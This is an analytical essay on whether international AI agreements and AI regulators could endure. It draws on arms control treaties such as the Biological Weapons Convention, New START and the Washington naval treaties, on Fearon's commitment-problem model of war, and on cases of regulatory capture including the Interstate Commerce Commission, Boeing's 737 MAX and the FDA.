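The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and was partly hidden behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the programme in 1992, after a defector had described it to the British. For about 17 years, the convention gained members and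 appeared to be working while one of its most powerful members was violating it.

This exposes a weak point in Barrett's model, because members can't punish cheating they don't detect. He argues that a treaty that deters countries from leaving can also deter them from cheating, since the worst punishment available for both is the same. But a state that expects to escape detection does better by signing and cheating than by staying out, because it benefits from the others' restraint and also has the weapons.

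The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and relevant factories, which inspectors visit. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none ever has. Members also restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. They can update the list of chemicals without ratifying a new treaty, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents after an attack with one in Salisbury, England.

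By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using such weapons, so inspections do not stop every country determined to cheat. But international investigators were able to establish what Syria had done, whereas it took over a decade for anyone to establish what caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union.

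Inspection probably explains only part of the difference. Chemical weapons are of limited use against an army with protective equipment, so the major powers gave up less by destroying them. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for, because a vaccine factory can grow dangerous germs and production can start from a tiny sample. Talks on adding inspections to the biological convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. AI companies will probably make the same argument against inspections.

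### Two missile treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences, so that neither side could hope to start a nuclear war and escape retaliation. Each side monitored the other's compliance by satellite. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later and then dismantled the radar.

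The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Helfer notes that the side that wanted to leave could decide for itself whether this had happened. The United States left in 2002, saying it needed defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, which were not parties to the treaty.

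The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had much stronger verification. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's factories. But the treaty allowed inspections for only 13 years, and they stopped in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019, complaining also that China was free to build such missiles. If the accusation against Russia was right, the treaty remained in force for at least five years after Russia had broken it. An AI agreement should not set an end date for inspections unless the danger will have passed by then.

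The ABM and INF treaties allowed amendments if both sides agreed, and the United States and the Soviet Union tightened the ABM Treaty in 1974. But they could not bind a third country by amending a two-party treaty. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries to join a global version of the INF Treaty, and none did.

### The landmine ban

The 1997 landmine treaty is the closest of these cases to an entrenched rule. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they cannot join with reservations. They can propose amendments, but those bind only the states that accept them. Members report on their own progress, and campaigners publish a yearly check, Landmine Monitor. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) cites the campaigners' count that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

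Supporters of the ban got such strict terms by negotiating outside the usual UN forum, where any state could block an agreement. As a result, the United States, China and Russia stayed out. The ban still seems to have influenced the United States for a while. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the country had made no new mines and had used them in only one incident, in 2002. In December 2025 the US defence secretary ordered a policy that would allow much wider use.

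Russia's invasion of Ukraine made antipersonnel mines more valuable to nearby countries. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and all had left by February 2026. Finland and Poland had been members only since 2012. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

A member of the treaty banning landmines has to explain its reasons and wait six months before it can leave. If it is in an armed conflict by then, its withdrawal is delayed (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The drafters presumably wanted to keep the ban in place when armies would most want mines, but the rule also gives a country that fears invasion a reason to leave while it still can. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the treaty does not allow.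 Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine had used mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). As Helfer warns, a strict exit rule can keep a state in a treaty without stopping it from breaking the rules.

### Easy problems and good designs

A treaty may last because its members never wanted to do what it forbids. Researchers have argued about this since the 1990s. Abram and Antonia Chayes held that states mostly obey treaties because they feel bound by them, and that formal penalties are rare and seldom work. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states comply so often because they avoid treaties that would require much of them.

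Barrett accepts the Chayeses' claim but finds that treaties may still achieve little, because no norm obliges a state to join one. For example, by 2008 almost every country had joined the 1992 United Nations climate convention and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require any country to cut emissions.

The Montreal Protocol also addressed an unusually easy problem. Barrett calculates that banning CFCs was so beneficial that every industrial country would have wanted to do it even if no other country did. The treaty's design probably mattered more for poorer countries. China and India joined after being promised money, which is better evidence that side payments helped than the treaty's total membership.

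Treaties can also attract states that don't intend to comply. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, so joining the Biological Weapons Convention required little change. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons, and could join safely because nobody would inspect it. A convention with strict inspections might have had fewer members, but membership would have been better evidence that a state had given up the weapons.

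The landmine ban has kept 162 of its 167 members, but most of them had little use for mines. When circumstances turned against the treaty, five of the countries with most reason to fear Russia left, and Ukraine stopped complying. Their behaviour is a better guide to how an AI ban might fare among states that badly want what it forbids.

### What the survivors had in common

Neither the notice required for leaving nor a permanent term explains which treaties lasted. The NPT and the two weapons conventions let members leave with about three months' notice. Both missile treaties required six months' notice and had no expiry date, yet they ended sooner. The number of parties explains some of the difference, because a two-party treaty ends when either party withdraws, whereas the NPT continued after North Korea left.

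In the treaties that did best, members could see a breach and had some reason to respond to it. Members of the Kyoto Protocol could see Canada's emissions but had nothing to gain by punishing Canada. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention would have had good reason to punish the Soviet Union but could not prove what it was doing. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention also let members update technical lists while keeping the central prohibition in place, as supporters of amendable rules recommend. Nobody can measure how much each feature contributed from eight treaties that differ in so many ways.

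AI combines features of several of these cases.

| Subject of the treaty | Can others see a breach? | Is there a substitute? | Whose cooperation matters? | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes, with some delay | Yes, at modest cost | A few producers, many users | Almost none |
| Greenhouse gases | Mostly | Partly, and costly in 1997 | All large economies | Low |
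| Nuclear weapons | Often, because the plants are large | Protection by an ally | Dozens of capable states | Very high |
| Chemical weapons | Fairly well, with inspectors | Conventional weapons | Many states | Limited |
| Biological weapons | Hardly | Other weapons | Many states, and small groups | Uncertain |
| Missiles and missile defences | Mostly | Other missiles | Two states at first, then more | High |
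| Landmines | Use, but not hidden stocks | Partly | Many states | High for a country facing invasion |
| The most capable AI | Large data centres, but not easily what they compute | Less capable or specialised AI | A few states and firms, probably more later | Potentially very high |

AI's most helpful resemblance is to nuclear weapons. Training the most capable AI takes large data centres full of specialised chips that few companies can make, much as building a bomb takes material from large, conspicuous plants. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell these chips to outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol's members refuse to trade in CFCs with non-members. But the penalty has to exceed what a country gains by staying out. In Barrett's example, a loss of 2 units was enough because staying out was worth only 1. The same loss would not deter a state that expected a military lead worth 20.

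Once someone has trained a model, controlling AI looks more like controlling biological weapons. A model is a file that people can copy, and research on defending against dangerous AI can resemble research on building it. Inspectors who can count the chips in a building may still not know what the chips are doing, so an agreement that relies only on inspecting buildings could fail in some of the same ways as the Biological Weapons Convention.

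Companies could sell permitted AI in place of the forbidden kind, as chemical companies sold substitutes for CFCs. That might satisfy most customers, but not a military that wants the forbidden kind because it is more powerful. The small number of leading AI powers is more encouraging. In Barrett's model, small groups cooperate more easily, so two leading powers could probably reach an agreement more easily than 150 countries could. But the missile treaties suggest that the two should decide at the start how to bring in a third country.

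Barrett recommends separate climate agreements for different gases and industries, because a single treaty is only as enforceable as its weakest part. The same approach could suit AI. States could limit large training runs, which inspectors might be able to check, in one treaty and military use in another, so that the first could survive if the second failed.

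## Whether agreements survive a change in the balance of power

The United States left both missile treaties partly because countries outside them were building missiles. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, regard this as normal. In their view, rules reflect what powerful states could get when they wrote them, and last until another state is strong enough to demand different ones.

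### The realist case

In 1981, Robert Gilpin gave the classic account of how shifts in power undermine international rules. The winners of a great war write the rules for trade, territory and diplomacy to suit themselves. Other states obey because the winners can punish them, and because some of the rules are useful. But the leading state must spend more and more to defend its position, while its technology spreads to rivals who don't bear that cost. Eventually the rules give the leader more than its strength could win, and a rival can gain by overturning them. Gilpin thought great powers had usually settled such mismatches with another war.

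A. F. K. Organski proposed *power-transition theory* in 1958. Countries industrialise at different times, so a latecomer can catch up much faster than international rules normally change. According to the theory, the danger of war is greatest when a challenger that dislikes the rules draws level with the leader. The United States overtook Britain without a war, which the theory's supporters attribute to Americans being content with most of the British order. That explanation is hard to test, because researchers can easily label a country satisfied just because it didn't fight.

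If realist theories of international relations are right, a treaty between today's leading AI powers will last about as long as their lead, regardless of how it can be amended.

### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

Realism explains why a rising state wants new terms, but not why the two sides can't agree on them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that the fact that nothing stops states from using force isn't enough to explain war. War is wasteful, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

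One of his answers is the *commitment problem*. A rising state may promise to stay moderate, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and nobody can enforce the promise. The declining state foresees this and may fight while it can still win. Southern slaveholders reasoned similarly about Lincoln's successors.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*, and the winner would keep the whole prize in both periods. If the declining state waits, its chance of winning falls by *D*. Fighting reduces its payoff by *c* per period, and it weights the second period by *d*.

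Fighting now is worth (*p* − *c*)(1 + *d*). To prevent a war, the rising state can give up the entire prize this period, which is worth 1. Next period it will offer only what the declining state could then get by fighting, *p* − *D* − *c*. The declining state therefore fights if

(*p* − *c*)(1 + *d*) > 1 + *d*(*p* − *D* − *c*),

which simplifies to *dD* > 1 − *p* + *c*. With *p* = 0.7, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9, *D* must exceed about 0.44, so the state fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 70% to below 26%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

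| Assumption | *D* must exceed |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.44 |
| The declining state is stronger now (*p* = 0.9) | 0.22 |
| Fighting costs nothing (*c* = 0) | 0.33 |
| The future matters less (*d* = 0.6) | 0.67 |
| The game lasts six periods instead of two | 0.11 |

The threshold is so low in the last row because one period's prize does little to make up for five periods of worse terms. The speed of a change can matter more than its size. In the last row's version, a sudden loss of 0.15 leads to war, but a state that loses 0.1 in each of five periods, 0.5 in total, never fights, because the rising state can compensate it for each small loss as it comes.

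Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the surplus, which is what would be left of the prize if each side first took what it could secure by fighting. His earlier article, *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), finds the same mechanism behind conflicts within states, including revolutions and civil wars.

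The two-period example assumes that both sides know all the numbers and care only about average results. It also assumes that nobody can enforce a promise or stop the decline, and that the rising state has all the bargaining power in the second period. If the declining state had that power instead, and war did both sides equal harm, the threshold would be 0.64 rather than 0.44, so the exact figure is not very informative.

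The theories also disagree about which state attacks. Organski mainly worried about the challenger, but in Fearon's model the rising state prefers peace because its position will improve if it waits. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they entered the Second World War. Japan is a useful test of whether agreements survive a shift in power because it had earlier belonged to an arms control system.

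### The Washington naval system

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. For every 5 tons of battleships the United States and Britain could each keep, Japan could keep 3, and France and Italy about 1.7 each. The five powers also agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies.

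Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave the treaties in two years. It demanded equal limits, walked out of a new conference in January 1936 when the other countries refused, and was free of the treaties at the end of that year.

The American economy was still several times larger than Japan's, so Japan could not have kept up even 60% of the American fleet in an unrestricted race. This counts against the realist explanation that Japan had outgrown its share. Japan's domestic politics had changed more than its relative strength. The army seized Manchuria in 1931 against the government's wishes. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the London limits, naval officers murdered a later prime minister in 1932, and the navy then forced out many of the admirals who supported the treaties.

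The commitment problem better explains what happened next. In 1940 the US Congress voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70%. Japanese planners expected their navy to shrink from roughly 70% of the American one in late 1941 to about 30% in 1944, and an American oil embargo made waiting even more damaging. Japan attacked in December 1941, before most of the new ships were ready. Its position at sea was about to decline fast, even if Monteiro and Debs are right that Japan was rising in general. The treaties had restrained the United States more than Japan, and Japan had given up that protection.

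### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one five-year extension. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) reports that presidents Biden and Putin agreed on the extension two days before the treaty would have expired. Russia stopped exchanging data and allowing inspections in 2023, but said it would respect the limits.

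In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

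The American explanation is close to the realist one. US Secretary of State Rubio argues in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control* that China has made two-party treaties obsolete by increasing its stockpile from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and that it will likely have over 1,000 by 2030. His under secretary, DiNanno (2026), adds in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that New START covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons, but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile and none of China's.

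A third power also makes it harder to agree on warhead limits. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026), from a British defence institute, explains that the United States has to consider deterring Russia and China together, while each of them compares itself with the United States alone. If the United States insisted on as many warheads as the other two combined, and each of them insisted on equality with the United States, no number above zero would satisfy all three.

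However, the timing does not fit this explanation well. Trump's first administration resisted extending New START in 2020 because it wanted China included, and Biden extended it two weeks after taking office. The president had changed, but the Chinese arsenal had hardly grown. In January 2026, Trump said he would make a deal with Russia without China. The United States would also have given up little by accepting Putin's offer, since RUSI judged that neither side was ready to begin a major buildup, although both could load stored warheads onto existing missiles.

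*Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial* (Baev, 2026) puts more weight on the war in Ukraine and on Trump, who dislikes binding obligations and had little reason to save a treaty that Obama signed and Biden extended. When Russia suspended the treaty, Putin demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join the talks. One expert in CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) says the limits were built for another time, but the article also says that Russia's invasion contributed directly to the treaty's end.

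American party politics had weakened arms control for years. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) finds that polarisation and elections best explain Senate opposition to New START. President Obama waited until after the 2010 midterms for the Senate vote on the treaty. *Brakeman or booster?*, which compares 24 American decisions on arms control treaties from 1963 to 2021, concludes that conservative sceptics in the Senate were one of the causes of arms control's decline. No Senate vote ended New START, but a new treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators.

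China's growth explains why the United States wants a different treaty, but the war and the change of president better explain why it gave up the old limits before it had one.

China has little reason to hurry into limits on nuclear weapons. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the American and Russian stockpiles at over 5,000 warheads each, so a freeze at current numbers would leave China far behind. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks. Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the three presidents set out no steps towards limits. The association's director complains in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*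 (2026) that there are still no negotiations with China or Russia.

### Can an order outlive its founder?

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry agrees that powerful states write the rules, but argues that they can write rules that outlast their dominance. A state that has just won a great war knows its advantage will shrink. It can accept limits on its power and give weaker states a say in return for their joining an order that will still serve it after it declines. Companies and governments then adapt to the order, until even a rising state may do better by joining it than by fighting it.

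In the two-period example, such an order would guarantee the declining state some amount *g* above what it could win by fighting next period. The threshold for *D* rises by *g*, so if *g* is 0.1, it goes from 0.44 to 0.54. But this works only if the rising state would lose allies or trade by breaking the guarantee.

Some evidence supports Ikenberry. The United States produced nearly half of the world's output just after the Second World War and produces about a quarter now, yet the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO still operate. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and grew rich under rules that others had written. But the United States is still the strongest military power, so the order has not yet had to survive without a dominant founder. The United States has also not always accepted the limits the order places on it. The World Trade Organization has been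 unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

The United Nations Security Council is harder for realists to explain. The main victors of 1945 gave themselves five permanent seats with vetoes. Britain and France still have theirs, while India, Japan and Germany have none. Members have enlarged the Council only once, in 1965, by adding four elected seats. Any change to the permanent seats needs the consent of all five holders, and none will vote to give up its own seat.

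Two of the permanent seats on the UN Security Council have followed power to some extent. In 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing instead of the one in Taiwan, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet seat. The Council therefore still includes the three countries with the most nuclear weapons, and this may be the kind of power its membership most needs to reflect.

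The Council has also lasted because it constrains its strongest members so little. A permanent member has no need to leave because it can veto any action against itself. It can also go to war without the Council's approval, as Russia did in Ukraine. At their November summit, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised to reform the United Nations, but Croucher points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) that they did not say what was wrong with it. An AI council with similar vetoes might also last for 80 years, but it could not stop a leading state from building a dangerous system.

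### When the lead changes within months

New START took nearly a year to negotiate and another eight months to get through the Senate. The leading AI developer may change more than once over a similar period. If negotiators divide computing power according to the parties' current strength, the shares could be out of date before the treaty takes effect.

The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this situation and claims that commitment problems create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. This is plausible if other states expect that system to be decisive, because *D* would then be close to everything they have. They would also have less drastic options than war, such as sabotaging data centres or secretly breaking a pause. Because *c* is low for these options, a smaller loss would be enough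 to provoke states to use them.

Some concessions would themselves cause a large shift in the balance of power. Powell discusses a strategic mountain pass, which makes whoever receives it much stronger in the next round of bargaining. Unlike ordinary territory, which states can trade a little at a time, control of a pass changes all at once. A model's weights are similar, because half of the file is useless and handing over all of it cannot be undone. Access to a model through a monitored service is easier to divide and to withdraw.

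Fast change has one advantage if nobody can predict its direction, because rivals should find it easier to agree before either knows who will be ahead. In the six-period version, a state that is certain to lose 0.3 next period will fight, but one that is equally likely to gain or lose 0.3 has an expected loss of zero and no reason to fight. This uncertainty may not last long, and governments have made little use of it. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

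Companies in the same country can maintain agreements more easily than states can, because courts can enforce their contracts. A company that falls behind would have less reason to abandon safety testing to catch up if it held shares in the leader or a legal right to use the leader's models. Between companies in rival countries, the reliability of such contracts depends on relations between their governments.

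### Remedies

A formula could adjust each member's share automatically, so that a rising state gets more without having to threaten anyone. This addresses Gilpin's problem but not Fearon's, since the declining state still loses part of its share. The adjustments also have to take effect without members' approval. The IMF has a formula for members' quotas, which largely determine their votes, but changing the quotas requires 85% of the votes, and the United States alone can block it. Members approved a larger quota for China in 2010, but it didn't take effect until 2016, after a long delay in the US Congress. In AI, a formula based on the number of chips each state owned would have another flaw, because it would reward states for buying more chips.

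Scheduled renegotiation is more flexible. It let the coffee quotas follow changes in production for decades, but production changed slowly because coffee trees take years to bear fruit. If an AI lead can change in six months, a review every five years comes too late. Frequent reviews, however, give a state a reason to stall if it expects to be stronger at the next one.

Joint control of an industry is meant to prevent the balance of power from shifting. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that West Germany could recover without alarming France. The industries stayed in private hands, but the authority could set rules for all of them. The arrangement lasted its full 50-year term. Rival AI powers would start from a much less favourable position, because West Germany was still under partial occupation and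 relied on American protection.

In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership, but the plan failed. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union did not trust it to give them up afterwards. A jointly owned AI laboratory would face a similar difficulty, because the host country could seize it. The owners could reduce this risk by placing essential computers in several countries, or by requiring keys from several governments to run the models.

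Limits on how fast anyone may advance act most directly on *D*. In the six-period example, they could replace a sudden loss that causes a war with a series of losses too small to cause one. The battleship pause worked roughly like this, although navies shifted some of the money to large cruisers, which the 1922 treaty did not limit in number. AI developers might likewise shift to methods that a limit on training did not cover.

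A speed limit also tends to keep the strongest states ahead, which is why Japan resented its naval ratio and China rejects a freeze. States that are behind might accept a limit more readily if it let them catch up slowly or gave them a share of the income from the leader's systems. The leader would have to believe that the other states would stop once they caught up, so inspections would need to work before then.

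## Whether regulators keep to their purpose

Inspectors can hold back an AI race only if they keep inspecting, but an agency's name, offices and budget often outlast the reason for creating it. An AI regulator could exist for a century and be useful for only the first decade. In *regulatory capture*, the companies an agency regulates steer it towards their interests and away from the public's. *Mission drift* is a gradual change in what an organisation pursues, whoever causes it. If a new government tells its AI safety agency to concentrate on helping exporters, the agency's mission has changed, but companies have not necessarily captured it.

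### Why an agency might change sides

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can fix prices or keep out new competitors, and companies will offer votes and campaign money in return. Suppose a licensing rule costs each of 100 million customers $2 a year and brings five companies $30 million each. Each company can afford lobbyists to defend the rule, but few customers would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $2.

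Stigler argued that most regulators never had a public purpose. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein had described how an agency that began with one could lose it. In his account, campaigners fight for years to get an agency, which starts out zealous but inexperienced. The campaigners then stop campaigning because they believe they have won, while the agency still has to deal with the industry every day. It comes to value good relations with the companies and eventually mainly protects them, until a scandal starts the cycle again.

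Regulators can come to favor the companies they regulate without being bribed. They often get their information from those companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this is a particular risk in AI, because officials who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. Officials may also go easy on a company they hope to work for. Some come to see the world as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls *cultural capture*, and they may sincerely believe they are serving the public.

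### How to prove it

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. They want accusers to define the public interest in a way that others could challenge, and to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They also want evidence that the industry intended this shift and did something that plausibly caused much of it. Showing that a company benefited isn't enough, since almost any rule makes somebody richer.

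Some famous cases fail this test. Scholars have long blamed broadcasters for a 1927 decision not to open more radio frequencies in the United States. But Moss and Carpenter recount in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer look found no improper pressure, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Suppose an AI testing rule prevents $10 billion of harm a year and costs $4 billion, and companies win exemptions that reduce the benefit by $3 billion. They would call this weak capture, because the rule still has a net benefit of $3 billion and abolishing it would make things worse. If the exemptions reduced the benefit by $7 billion, the rule would cost more than the harm it prevented, and they would call this strong capture. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. They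 also think companies now try to weaken rules more often than they use them to shut out competitors.

The hardest part of the test is identifying the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could infer it from the laws Congress has passed, but this doesn't help if the industry shaped those laws. Carpenter and Moss admit that their test will miss some real cases of capture, and cultural capture in particular leaves few documents behind. A high standard of proof makes sense for a historian assigning blame, but people designing a new AI agency have less reason to wait for proof before protecting it from capture.

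### The Interstate Commerce Commission

The US Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, after farmers and merchants complained that railways charged unfair rates. Courts soon limited its powers. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and future attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish it. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, even though this was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean towards the railways' view as it aged.

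Scholars have often quoted this letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction. For the next 25 years it was a poor one. Congress let the commission set maximum rates in 1906, and the commission then refused several increases that the railways badly wanted. This doesn't fit Bernstein's life cycle either, because the agency was toughest about twenty years after it was created, when it had new legal powers.

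The commission's later decades fit better. In 1935 Congress gave it control over trucking between states. A trucker who wanted a new route had to show that the public needed it, and existing carriers could object. From 1948 carriers could also agree on rates together without breaking competition law. When reformers tried to open the industry in the late 1970s, the established truckers and their union fought to keep the rules. Their resistance is good evidence of intent and action by the industry, though Congress had written many of the rules. The railways did much worse, since the commission often stopped them from cutting rates or closing lines that lost money.

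Congress removed most of the controls in 1980 and abolished the commission at the end of 1995, after 108 years. For much of that time, its strongest defenders were companies it protected from competition.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from it. By the early 1970s, some of its own researchers doubted that the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work, and critics questioned its officials about this in long public hearings. In 1974, Congress split the agency, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to another body.

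The split did not change attitudes at once, because the new regulator inherited the old one's safety staff. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The regulator became much stricter afterwards, and no American power reactor has melted down since. The accident may have done more than the reorganisation to bring this about.

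A regulator that drifts from its founding purpose does not always harm the public. In 2024 Congress told the US nuclear regulator to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Supporters of the change thought the agency had become so cautious that hardly anyone could build a reactor. After fifty years, the change moved the agency part of the way back towards promoting nuclear energy, but elected politicians made it openly, and they may have been right.

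### Boeing's own inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed these employees itself. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and some of the FAA officials assessing it did not learn of the change. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave the software out of pilots' manuals. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about how the software worked.

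A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. FAA staff then estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157.

The Boeing case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than the railway case. The public interest in safe aircraft is clear, and Boeing had both hidden information and lobbied for more delegation. But Congress had also encouraged delegation for years. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the employees who do the checks and forbids managers from interfering with them. AI laws that let developers choose their own auditors repeat part of the arrangement that existed before the 2020 law.

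### An agency that mostly held out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a better record. In 1960 a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more evidence of safety, and kept refusing despite repeated pressure from the company. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress then required companies to prove that new drugs work, and the agency has enforced this standard for over sixty years.

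Moss and Carpenter describe research comparing the FDA and two other health agencies with the much weaker bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had built up their own scientific expertise and allies outside the industry, and the general news media and consumer and health specialists followed their work closely. The FDA's legal position also helps. A company can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it, so withholding evidence delays its own product. The gun bureau has to find violations after the fact, and Congress has restricted how often it may inspect a dealer.

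The FDA has lapses too. In 2021 it approved an Alzheimer's drug, Aduhelm, although none of its 11 outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked. Three of the advisers resigned in protest.

### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said companies set the agenda, for example by promoting the idea that regulation is harmful. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Most feared weak or absent rules more than rules that protect big companies from small ones. Yet most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

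They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so there is little agreement on what the public interest is, and capture has to be measured against it. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. These figures show that industry tried to influence policy, but not whether it succeeded.

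Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a darker view in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, identifying 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. These include lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers, and officials leaving to join AI companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The list suggests where to look for capture, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard, each instance would count as capture only with evidence that it moved policy away from the public interest.

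Groups other than AI companies could also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It expects doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies to press the regulator to protect their own work. A regulator that spent its time blocking AI tutors might have little time left to deal with dangerous models.

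### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI groups spent $72.3 million on the 2026 US congressional elections, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Of this, $27.9 million came from groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that put the total at $79 million.

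Few people expected the pro-safety side to outspend the industry side. Leading the Future, the main industry network, started with over $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

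The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and its rival Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear win for the industry. In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it had entered.

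Gage warns that the effect of the campaign money is hard to isolate because Democrats won so widely. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. Campaign money can also have an effect without winning elections, by frightening politicians into silence. One donor told Curi that he gave to the pro-safety side to prevent that.

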